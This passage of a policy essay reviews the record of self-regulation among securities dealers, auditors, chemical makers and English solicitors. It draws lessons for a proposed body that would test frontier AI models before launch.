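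The NYSE's regulators already worked in a group with its own surveillance, examination and enforcement divisions. The exchange's internal auditors warned in 1996 and 1999 that the checks were too weak. In 1999, after an earlier scandal, the SEC also ordered the exchange to watch its floor traders more closely. The group still treated violations as minor offences, like traffic tickets. The SEC's order does not describe dealers vetoing cases, as they could at the NASD, so weak procedures and low expectations explain more of this failure than direct interference does.

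### The pay scandal and the new board

The NYSE's board changed because of a controversy over executive pay that had little to do with specialists. In the summer of 2003 the exchange disclosed that it had paid its chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso, $139.5 million in retirement benefits and other deferred pay. His total entitlement came to $187.5 million, and he resigned on September 17, according to CBS News' *NYSE Seeks Probe Of Grasso Payday*.

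The amount shocked people, but the more serious issue for a regulator was that heads of large Wall Street firms sat on the exchange board that approved it, so Grasso owed part of his pay to people whose firms he regulated. The SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, asked whether the payout would compromise the exchange's ability to regulate investment banks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Rips Huge Grasso Pay Package*. An internal investigation later concluded that Grasso had in effect picked friends for the committee that set his pay and might have received $125 million too much, according to the same newspaper's *Flaws Cited in Grasso Pay Process*.

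The SEC approved a new constitution for the New York Stock Exchange in December 2003 by five votes to none. About 98 percent of the exchange's members had endorsed it, according to HeraldNet's *Feds approve revamped NYSE*. The old board had 24 members and up to three managers. The SEC's *NYSE Rulemaking* (2003) describes a new board of six to 12 directors, plus the chairman and the chief executive. Everyone but the chief executive must be independent of the exchange's management, members and listed companies.

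Industry representatives moved to a separate Board of Executives with 20 to 25 other members, which advised the chief executive but could not adopt rules. A new chief regulatory officer reported to a committee of independent directors, which set the regulators' budget and staffing and recommended the pay of senior regulatory staff. Officers of the exchange could no longer recommend people for the board or its committees, as Grasso had done.

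Members kept some influence. Industry executives recommended candidates for at least a fifth of the elected seats, and no fewer than two, and 40 members could nominate a candidate by petition. These candidates still had to meet the independence test. SEC commissioner Roel Campos (2003), in *Statement Regarding the NYSE Approval Order*, called the plan only the "start of the beginning" and said he could not have supported it if it were the end.

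The exchange uncovered the specialists' trading and began investigating it under its old board, before the pay scandal. In June 2002 it found that one specialist had been interpositioning heavily. It then studied every stock over a three-month period, reported in December 2002 that the practice was widespread, and opened a broader investigation. The independent directors on the new board can take more credit for what followed, including a larger regulatory staff, a unit that checked whether surveillance worked, and the transfer of trading investigators into the enforcement division.

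The SEC's April 2005 settlement with the exchange added safeguards beyond the new board. The exchange set aside $20 million for an outside auditor to examine its regulation of floor traders every two years through 2011, and agreed to test video and audio surveillance on the trading floor (SEC, 2005). An outside audit can catch problems that staff miss and so never report to the independent directors.

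### The merger that created FINRA

By 2007 the largest brokerage firms answered to both the NASD and the NYSE, each with its own examiners and rulebook. That year the NASD merged with the parts of the NYSE's regulatory arm that examined firms, brought cases and ran arbitration to form FINRA. By the end of 2008 FINRA oversaw 4,895 firms and about 665,000 brokers.

The NASD had sold its stake in Nasdaq in stages between 2000 and 2006, so its successor, FINRA, did not own the stock market that had distracted the NASD. The sale separated regulation from business more fully than a subsidiary with its own board did, because FINRA did not gain when companies chose Nasdaq over the NYSE. Directors without industry ties had overseen the NYSE's regulators, but the merger that created FINRA weakened this protection by reserving 10 board seats for the industry.

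| Reform | What prompted it | Main change | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASD, 1996 | A study of prices and an SEC inquiry | Members' committees could no longer block charges | The NASD still owned Nasdaq |
| NYSE, 2003 | The chairman's pay | Regulators answered to independent directors | The exchange still owned its regulator |
| FINRA, 2007 | Duplicate regulation | The regulator no longer owned a stock market | Firms still paid for it and elected some governors |

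Scandal or the cost of duplication, rather than apparent bias in board votes, prompted each change. This makes the effect of separation hard to isolate, because new staff, money and outside scrutiny usually came with it.

### Stanford and Madoff

Two frauds tested the separated model. Allen Stanford's companies sold investors about $7.2 billion of what they called certificates of deposit from an offshore bank, and Bernard Madoff ran a fraud with losses of about $64 billion. Both men controlled brokerage firms that the NASD and then FINRA examined. In April 2009 FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out what had gone wrong, and they published their findings in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009).

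The warnings about Stanford included an anonymous letter in 2003 that called the business a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst who had been taught that certificates of deposit were generally not securities decided that the regulator had no authority over them and forwarded the letter to the SEC. The database note recorded only that there was no jurisdiction, so examiners in the Dallas office had no reason to look for the letter and did not read it until 2009.

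In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office sent a five-page letter explaining why the promised returns were implausible. The Dallas staff cut their investigation short, again because of doubts about jurisdiction, and the case ended with a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. No fraud investigation began until January 2008. Customers of Stanford's brokerage firm held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004, and the fraud grew almost fivefold before the SEC shut it down in February 2009.

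The case also raises the familiar worry about regulators who go to work for the industry. Bernerd Young, who ran the Dallas office until 2003, joined Stanford's firm in June 2006 to manage its compliance. Bowsher and colleagues found nothing to suggest that this compromised later examinations. The 2005 failure came before the move, so it needs another explanation.

Madoff hid the fraudulent part of his business more carefully. He ran it on a separate floor with separate bank accounts and left it out of the forms he gave FINRA. Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence that FINRA had received a tip, although examiners saw some suspicious payments they might have followed up. FINRA had no power to enforce the law on investment advisers, which covered the fraudulent business. Its routine examinations also relied almost entirely on what firms reported about themselves. In its *Testimony Before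 the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, FINRA told the Senate that it or its predecessor had examined Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for 20 years. Those frequent examinations were no substitute for checking the data with an outside source.

The SEC missed the Madoff fraud too. A review for its inspector general found that SEC examiners had not obtained independent trading data, which would probably have exposed the fictitious trades (SEC 2009). The SEC made much the same mistake as FINRA even though it has no industry governors and no member firms whose fees it could lose, so members' influence can't be the main explanation for FINRA's failure.

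The recommendations therefore dealt more with competence and authority than with the board. Bowsher and colleagues wanted a dedicated fraud unit, better training, a database that showed examiners every complaint about a firm, and checks of firms' data with banks and auditors. They also wanted Congress to give FINRA power over investment advisers, which would have helped in a case like Madoff's but would also have made FINRA larger. In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, Ketchum promised to use the findings to strengthen the organization.

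An AI regulator would face the same two gaps. If its rules covered only models a developer planned to release, a dangerous model the developer used internally could fall outside them, as Madoff's advisory business fell outside FINRA's. If its testers relied on logs the developer supplied, even a separate enforcement staff could reach the wrong answer.

### Brokers who offend again

Large frauds are rare, so what happens to brokers after ordinary misconduct is a better measure of everyday enforcement. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half lost their jobs afterwards, but many found work at other firms, which tended to employ more people with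 similar records.

The pattern suggests that penalties left many risky people in the business. But it doesn't show that FINRA protected its members, because FINRA's rules allow firms to hire most people with a disciplinary record, and the study has no comparison group under a different regulator. The misconduct counted in the study also includes settled customer complaints, and a firm may settle for reasons other than guilt.

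Investors can look up a broker's past on BrokerCheck, a public database that FINRA runs. Brokers can ask arbitrators to recommend erasing a customer's complaint from it, and a court must then confirm the decision. In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found that brokers who had erased a complaint were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that some of the erased complaints were true.

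The arbitrators often heard only one side, because a customer who had already received a settlement had little reason to come back and oppose the broker's request to clear a record. FINRA runs arbitration as a service, apart from its enforcement department, so having separate prosecutors did not prevent this. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a broker who brings a case only to clear a record must win the unanimous agreement of three randomly selected arbitrators. Because they are chosen at random, arbitrators can't earn their next appointment by being lenient, the same problem that random selection addressed for auditors in Gujarat.

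### Large firms, small firms and FINRA's defense

FINRA's defenders can point to a long list of penalties. Bowsher and colleagues reported that in an average year from 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled 21 firms, banned 433 brokers, collected $97.4 million in fines and won $105 million in compensation for customers. In 2008, settlements over auction-rate securities alone returned more than $1.1 billion to investors. A captured regulator would be unlikely to ban hundreds of people from its own industry every year.

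These totals aren't broken down by firm size. Critics say FINRA is harder on small firms than on large ones. Kahn reported that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement head, has said that fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar penalty cheaper than proper compliance. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at large companies such as JPMorgan Chase.

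Gadinis, the law professor who favors an independent standard-setter for AI, found a similar imbalance at the SEC. His 2012 study of its cases against brokerage firms showed that cases against big firms were more likely to name only the company, and that employees of big firms were less likely to be banned from the industry. Big firms can afford better lawyers and spread responsibility across more people, so they may have some advantage under any regulator. It would therefore be a mistake to blame FINRA's board for all of its leniency.

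FINRA also has trouble using new powers against its members. It gained the authority to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors away from them, but it labeled no firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 brokerages that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, and it relied on public information, so FINRA may have had reasons that outsiders couldn't see. Still, an independent committee should ask why a year passed without a single case.

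FINRA faced opposing criticisms in 2025 and 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics call it too close to the firms that pay for it, while small brokers, including Alpine Securities and Frank Black, have told the courts that it has too much power over them. In 2025 FINRA began reviewing its rules under a program called FINRA Forward, partly to remove requirements that no longer suited how firms work.

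Both complaints could be right, since the NASD of the early 1990s pursued the small firms that dealers disliked and was lenient with the dealers. FINRA could test the charge by publishing, for each case, the size of the firm, the harm to customers, the penalty its staff first proposed, and the final penalty. If large firms paid less for the same harm, comparing the two penalties would show whether the staff had asked for less or someone above them had cut it.

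## Does a self-regulator need a public authority above it? The record of accountants and solicitors

The SEC supervised both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange throughout their scandals, and it missed the Nasdaq dealers' custom for years. SAFA's founders, who want a self-regulatory body without a supervisor, could reasonably ask what a supervisor adds. The histories of American accountants and English solicitors help answer this, because each profession largely policed itself for decades before a legislature put a public authority above it. The American chemical industry ran a safety program with no supervisor.

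### Why a members' body investigates too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this problem mathematically. A customer hires a broker to invest money. The investment will return either 200 or 20, and only the broker sees which. If it returns 200, a dishonest broker can report 20 and keep the other 180. The broker may be kept honest by the fear of an investigation and a fine, or by a success fee that the customer pays when the broker reports 200. If investigations are rare, the fee has to be large.

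A body run by the brokers decides how often to investigate. Competition would normally push fees down, but customers won't choose a broker with a very low fee because they know that broker would cheat. Rare investigations therefore keep every broker's fee high without any agreement on prices. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), an earlier version of this analysis, showed that if brokers don't mind risk, controlling enforcement is worth as much to them as a monopoly.

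*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) works through the model with numbers. In its main example, the investment succeeds one time in four. Brokers dislike risk, so their satisfaction is measured by the square root of the money they receive. An honest broker receives the fee, *f*, while a cheat keeps 180 if nobody investigates and loses everything if somebody does. If the chance of an investigation is *p*, a broker does at least as well by being honest when √*f* is at least (1 − *p*) × √180. The smallest fee that keeps brokers honest is therefore 180 × (1 − *p*)².

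Customers also pay for the investigations, and some have better alternatives for their money than others. The table shows three possible policies, with payoffs in points. The fees and shares of customers follow from the example's assumptions.

| Chance of an investigation | Smallest fee that keeps brokers honest | Customers who take part | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
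| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Without a public authority above it, the members' body chooses 32 percent. At zero, the fee would take the whole gain from a good investment, so most customers would stay away. At 67 percent, customers would be better off, but the fee would fall by three-quarters.

Now suppose the government can also investigate, after seeing what the members' body does. Each government investigation costs 40, compared with 10 for the body, because the government knows the business less well. If the body does nothing, the government investigates 67 percent of cases, and the members get 8 points. If the body investigates 32 percent, the government investigates another 32 percent, and the members get 10. If the body investigates 67 percent, the government doesn't investigate, and the members get 11. The members do best in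 the last case, so the body more than doubles its own investigations.

The members gain only one point by choosing the strict policy over the lax one, so the result depends on their belief that the government would act. If they expected it to stay out, they would go back to 32 percent and collect 17 points. The government also adds nothing in this model if it wants no more enforcement than the industry does or cannot see how often the body investigates.

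In their 2000 version, DeMarzo and colleagues found that a members' body might investigate less when investigations became cheaper. It investigated more when customers had better alternatives, since a customer who can easily leave is harder to overcharge.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the predictions on 168 people in a Prague laboratory in 2011. In each of ten rounds, one player chose a rate of investigation for the members' body, and a second player saw that choice and responded for the government. In the last rounds, between 50 and 60 percent of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11 percent expected from random choices. By the end, players in the government's role nearly always picked their best response. The members' body was the harder role because its player had to work out in advance what the government would do.

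Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the experiment supports the model. That seems a little too strong, since four pairs in ten did not match the model's prediction. The players also read their payoffs from a table, so the experiment can't show whether real agencies behave like the government in the model. But players had trouble anticipating what the government would do, which suggests that a supervisor's threat works better when the industry has seen it carried out.

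### A chemical industry program without penalties

In the model, customers can leave a lax industry, but people who live near a chemical plant usually can't. They can only complain, sue or ask for regulation, and in the 1980s more of them did. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

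The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run pollution programs but not to reach any particular level of emissions. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, whose board was made up of chemical executives. No outsider checked the grades. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

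King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used federally required emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

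When the program began, its members polluted more than similar companies. Dirty companies may have joined to hide behind the program's good name, or because they had the most to learn. Later results favor the first explanation. In the simpler calculations, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than companies outside the program. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the program had done harm. None of their calculations showed that it sped up improvement.

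The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. The faster improvement came from companies outside Responsible Care, while members continued at roughly their old pace, so the industry total alone would have made the program look effective. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned the public's attention toward non-members. However, members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully, and the study explained only a small part of the variation between companies.

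King and Lenox worried that a common code could act as a smoke screen, because companies displaying the same badge are harder to tell apart. Similarly, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) finds that a members' body that investigates its own industry can crowd out the penalty that a bad reputation would have imposed. A weak body can therefore be worse than none if its existence makes customers or neighbors less watchful.

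The nuclear industry did better with a similar idea. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had few members, and they barely competed with one another. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which one scholar called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. This resembles the model in that a government agency could act where the institute couldn't, but the commission also regulated the plants directly. The comparison is imperfect because the two industries differed in size and competition as well as in supervision.

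By 2002 the chemical association, under a new name, had replaced the codes and required outside verification of a new security program, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the Chronicle that public pressure and more efficient production had done most to clean up the industry. Later research on the years before these changes better accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the program. Other work has credited the program with reducing accidents, which hurt the company as well as its neighbors. If both findings are right, companies followed the codes where doing so benefited them.

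According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the underlying difficulty is that a failure often harms the whole industry. A company that skimps keeps all of the savings but shares the damage to the industry's reputation with its rivals.

### A watchdog that depended on the accountants

American accountants had more than a code. They had compulsory inspections and a board of outsiders to oversee them.

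In 1977 Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings on whether the federal government should regulate auditors, the accountants who check companies' published accounts. The Penn Central railroad had gone bankrupt, and other companies had hidden bribes to foreign officials from their auditors. To avoid a law, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's trade association, offered to regulate auditors itself. Firms that audited public companies joined a special section of the institute, and every three years each had another accounting firm examine its quality controls, a process called peer review. By 2001 about 1,200 firms belonged, and they audited some 17,000 companies.

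A five-member Public Oversight Board oversaw the section. In the board's last years, its members included a former head of Lockheed Martin, a former SEC commissioner and the chief executive of a large pension fund. Two of the five had been partners in big accounting firms, but both had left more than 20 years earlier. Formally, the board chose its own members and set its own budget, but dues from the accounting firms funded it, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

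In 1978 John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told Congress that people would probably see peer review as mutual back-scratching. He also doubted that a part-time board could replace regulation by law. Charles Bowsher, who chaired the board from 1999 and later led FINRA's review of the Stanford and Madoff cases, recalled the warning in Senate testimony in 2002, but he still thought that peer review had brought real improvements in its first years, when the threat of legislation was recent.

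The board was tested over auditors' independence. An auditor may not own shares in a company it audits, and the SEC had found violations of its independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In December 1999 the SEC asked the board to check whether the other large firms were complying. The firms had a lot at stake because, as the Journal of Accountancy noted, by then they earned more from consulting than from auditing.

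On May 3, 2000, David Brumbeloe, the director of the accountants' section, wrote to the board's executive director that the section would not pay any invoice for the special reviews until everyone had agreed on whether and how the reviews would take place (Brumbeloe, 2000). The board had the legal right to set its budget, but the section was its only source of money.

In a letter that September, the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, wrote that several firms and the institute had cut off the funding and that his staff had negotiated a narrower program (SEC, 2000). The board would now look at whether the firms had good systems for preventing violations, and its public reports would not disclose the violations themselves. But the board wrote in its last report that it had never managed to carry out the reviews.

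A separate argument over a formal charter for the board lasted more than a year. The charter took effect in February 2001 and capped the board's funding at $5.2 million, though the accountants could authorize more.

DeMarzo and colleagues' model would predict this dependence when the government's threat is weak. Bowsher testified that in August 2000 neither his board nor the expert panel advising on reform thought Congress was likely to create a regulator by law. The firms presumably thought the same, and they could refuse to pay with little risk beyond a letter of complaint.

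Even with more money, the board would also have lacked the powers to do the job. The profession's investigators couldn't compel anyone to testify, and they usually had no access to the papers from the audit in question. They postponed disciplinary cases during lawsuits, which often took years. Bowsher added that peer reviewers didn't examine audits under investigation or in litigation, which left out the work most likely to be bad.

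On January 17, 2002, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new regulator. He had discussed the plan with the institute and the five largest firms but not with the board. Three days later the board voted to disband. Its members compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client it can no longer check.

### What peer reviews told clients

The most damaging case for peer review was Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen in 2001 and extended its work after Enron collapsed. It found reasonable assurance that Andersen's controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had also reported no problems after reviewing the firm in 1998. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that the 2001 review criticized how Andersen documented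 some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees, but the overall opinion was clean. Within months Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

Evidence from inside the SEC suggested that the clean review of a bad firm was part of a pattern. According to CFO's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, a draft report commissioned by Arthur Levitt, Pitt's predecessor as SEC chairman, indicated that the five largest firms often found serious flaws in one another's audits and then gave one another high marks in public. The report was never published, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that it "just petered out" after Pitt took over. Pitt had been a lawyer for all five firms and for the institute, though CNN Money (2002) noted that there was no specific information that he had canceled the report.

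Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, reached a more favorable conclusion from a much larger sample. They collected 1,001 peer reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many clients each firm gained and lost in the following year. They reasoned that clients would ignore worthless reviews.

| Reviewer's opinion | Firms | Average change in clients over the next year |
|---|---|---|
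| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
| Passed, with significant weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

Hilary and Lennox found two signs that clients were reacting to the reviews rather than to problems they already knew about. Client gains and losses had no significant link with the opinion in the year before a review, only after it came out. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, and not to those they could. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have audited a company that the SEC later cited for misleading accounts, which suggests that the opinions reflected real differences in audit quality.

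The study's findings and the critics' complaints can both be right because they mostly concern different firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one client registered with the SEC. Only seven were national firms, and Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because its review overlapped with the Enron scandal. The critics were complaining about the few giants that audited most large companies and reviewed one another. A review system can help small companies choose a local accountant and still fail to catch problems at a firm like Andersen, which audited Enron. Hilary and Lennox also acknowledge that their study can't show how many problems the reviewers missed.

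They did find that the choice of reviewer mattered. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews, one accounting firm reviewed another, and the firm under review could choose its reviewer. Reviewers from outside the firm's market gave more favorable opinions than reviewers with an office within 50 miles, who competed for the same clients. Teams that the institute appointed were also stricter. This somewhat supports Thomas's argument that members want their rivals scrutinized. But the study can't show whether the local rivals were more honest or merely harsher, and a firm that can pick its reviewer has a reason to avoid them.

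### The board that Congress created, and its supervisor

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Harvey Pitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had already said that "the era of self-regulation of the accounting profession is over", according to Accountancy Age's *The self-regulation conundrum*.

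The new design addressed the failures of the old system almost one by one. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but firms can't audit a public company without registering with it. Its own staff inspect registered firms, the largest every year. It can demand documents and testimony, fine firms and ban individuals. Exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified public accountants, and an accountant may chair it only after five years out of practice. Members work full time and may not share in an accounting firm's profits. The money comes mainly from fees on the companies whose accounts need auditing, as recommended by the old board, which wrote that funding must be "beyond the reach of the profession".

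The Public Oversight Board had recommended that the heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury jointly appoint the new board's members, and that members be removable only by a two-thirds vote of the board. Congress instead gave the appointments to the SEC, which need only consult the other two. The SEC also approves the new board's rules and budget and hears appeals from its decisions. The law at first let the SEC remove a member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now remove members at will.

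The cap on accountants' seats on the PCAOB's board didn't prevent conflicts of interest among its staff. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB inspector who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and contacts still at the board supplied more. KPMG staff used the lists to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, and several people involved were convicted of crimes. This could happen even if none of the five board members favored KPMG, as long as someone on the staff wanted a better-paid job there.

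In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the five-member board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after 40 years there (PCAOB, 2026), long enough ago to qualify. Another appointee, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office. In *A New Day at the PCAOB*, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer interprets the appointments as a shift toward priorities friendlier to the industry. The SEC had also cut the board's budget by 9.4 percent and reduced its members' pay, CFO Dive reported.

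A retired partner isn't necessarily lenient, and the old board's chairman, Bowsher, had been a partner at Andersen. The PCAOB's record since then is mixed. In August 2026 it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which represented shareholders, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that in November the board revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms, the most it has ever revoked at once. The number alone doesn't show that the board was severe, since revoking a tiny firm's registration is easy compared with confronting one of the largest firms.

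The same month, the board divided its enforcement staff into five units, including one for the global firms and one for superintelligence (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). On September 30, a federal court in Washington rejected two anonymous auditors' challenge to the board's disciplinary proceedings (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). Logothetis has nevertheless warned that the board could become obsolete unless it modernizes within three to five years (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns*).

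Accountants can no longer cut off the PCAOB's funding, but the SEC can. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the government tries to do its best for customers. A real supervisor may have other aims, and its power over board seats and budgets can then weaken enforcement. The PCAOB has the supervision that the old board lacked, but it is also more exposed to a change of president than the old board was. Thomas tries to guard against this danger by letting only an AI board remove its own members.

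### The Law Society's complaints

Solicitors are the lawyers people in England and Wales usually consult first, for a house purchase, a divorce or a lawsuit. Their professional association, the Law Society, used to write their rules and handle complaints about them as well as represent them.

In the early 1980s a businessman named Leslie Parsons complained about a bill of about £197,000 from Glanville Davies, a solicitor who sat on the Law Society's council. A court official had cut the bill to about £67,000, but the society, judging one of its own leaders, declined to discipline Davies. Parsons had to pay lawyers to take the case to the High Court, which in 1983 struck Davies off the list of people allowed to practice.

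The society responded by moving complaints into a separate bureau in 1986 and replacing it with a new office ten years later. Both still belonged to the society, solicitors still paid for them, and delays continued. In 1999 Parliament allowed the government to appoint a commissioner who could set targets for handling complaints, and in 2006 the commissioner fined the society more than £200,000 for an inadequate plan. The fine shows that the supervisor used its power, and how little the society had changed on its own after 20 years of reorganizations.

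By then the government had asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the whole system. His report, published in December 2004, compared giving all regulation of lawyers to a single new public authority with leaving it to the professions under a public board that could overrule them. Clementi chose a version of the second model, on the condition that each profession separate the people who regulated its members from the people who represented them. This kept lawyers' knowledge and money in the system, and meant that the same council would no longer both lobby for solicitors and discipline them.

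The Law Society set up the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) as a separate arm in 2007. The Legal Services Act of that year created the Legal Services Board to supervise all the legal professions. Most of its members must be non-lawyers, and its rules require the same of the SRA's board. The Legal Services Board approves changes to the SRA's rules, and it can publicly censure the SRA, fine it, give it binding directions and ultimately recommend that it lose its role. In 2010, a new Legal Ombudsman outside the professions took over complaints about poor service.

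Few regulators have adopted so many of the usual safeguards at once. It is hard to say how much the reforms helped, because they came together and no part of the profession stayed under the old rules for comparison. Moving complaints to an independent office removed the conflict of interest in the Glanville Davies case, but by the early 2020s the Legal Ombudsman had long queues of its own.

### Axiom Ince and SSB

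In October 2023 the SRA shut down Axiom Ince, a law firm with about 1,400 staff. More than £60 million of its clients' money was missing. The firm had started small, and that year it had bought two much larger practices, including the shipping firm Ince.

The Legal Services Board asked Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm, to examine the SRA's conduct. Its report, published in October 2024, concluded that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. Among other things, the SRA had relied on the regulated firm's own evidence of how much money was in its client accounts when it could have asked the bank. FINRA and the SEC had made the same mistake with Madoff. The SRA disputed parts of the report, and the Legal Services Board began enforcement action that could lead to binding directions.

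Leniency toward a member is a poor explanation for this failure. Most of the SRA's board members were not solicitors, and other solicitors had good reason to want the firm stopped, because they pay into the fund that compensates clients for stolen money. The SRA raised those payments sharply after the collapse. Firms that followed the rules lost money because the SRA was slow, and they had no board seats they could have used to delay it.

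The second case, the collapse of the Sheffield firm SSB Group, hurt people who had much less money. SSB took on large numbers of claims over badly installed cavity wall insulation and told homeowners they would pay nothing if they lost. Many of the claims failed or were dropped, SSB went into administration in January 2024, and the other side's lawyers sent some of its former clients bills for tens of thousands of pounds. The supervisor commissioned a second review from Carson McDowell, published in October 2025, which again faulted the SRA. The SRA had received complaints about SSB for years before the collapse but had been slow to treat them as signs of one large problem.

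Examiners missed the early warning about Stanford's bank for a similar reason, and medical boards with more staff disciplined doctors more often. A board with a majority of non-lawyers can ask why a file has been open for a year, but only if staff have connected the complaints and brought it the file.

The supervisor's part in these cases is harder to excuse. The Legal Services Board is a small body that periodically assesses the SRA's performance, largely from what the SRA tells it. It could punish a failure, and it commissioned two blunt reports, but both came after clients had lost their money. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the government sees how often the members' body investigates before deciding what to do. The Legal Services Board would have come closer to that if its own staff had regularly reopened a random sample of the SRA's closed complaints, much as the engineering colleges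 in Gujarat repeated one reading in five.

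## How far the record carries over to pre-launch standards for AI

Differences between AI and older self-regulated trades make some lessons from those trades stronger and others much weaker. Brokers, accountants and solicitors work in trades with thousands of firms, while an AI body would start with about five members and would decide whether each could sell its most important product. Its staff would study models that outsiders have never seen, using tests that may stop working within months. The people hurt by a mistake might never have been the developer's customers.

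### Five members that nobody can expel

FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year, and the securities market carried on without them. If a compulsory AI body expelled Google, it would keep the company's new models off the American market and disrupt every business that relies on them, so a threat to expel Google would be hard to believe.

Auditing is a closer parallel than brokerage. The accountants' oversight board revoked 97 registrations in November 2026, but KPMG kept auditing after its staff used stolen inspection lists. An AI body would need smaller penalties that it could actually impose, such as delaying one model or fining a developer by the day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year.

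The nuclear industry's institute also had few members, but they barely competed. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a pre-launch test decides when a competitor's product reaches those customers. This makes the dental board and Hydrolevel cases more relevant to AI than most of FINRA's work, which concerns how brokers treat their clients. It also weakens Thomas's argument that members want their rivals scrutinized, since a developer gains from a delay to a rival's model whether or not that model is dangerous.

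How far rivals could abuse a test depends on whether failing it stops a launch. Hassabis would eventually require models to pass before they could be sold in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Amodei argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the Commerce Department's testing center to evaluate the most capable models before release but would not let it block them. The developer would publish the findings and its response. Under OpenAI's plan, rivals would gain little from manipulating a test, but the company selling a dangerous model would still decide whether to launch it.

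### Secret models and short-lived tests

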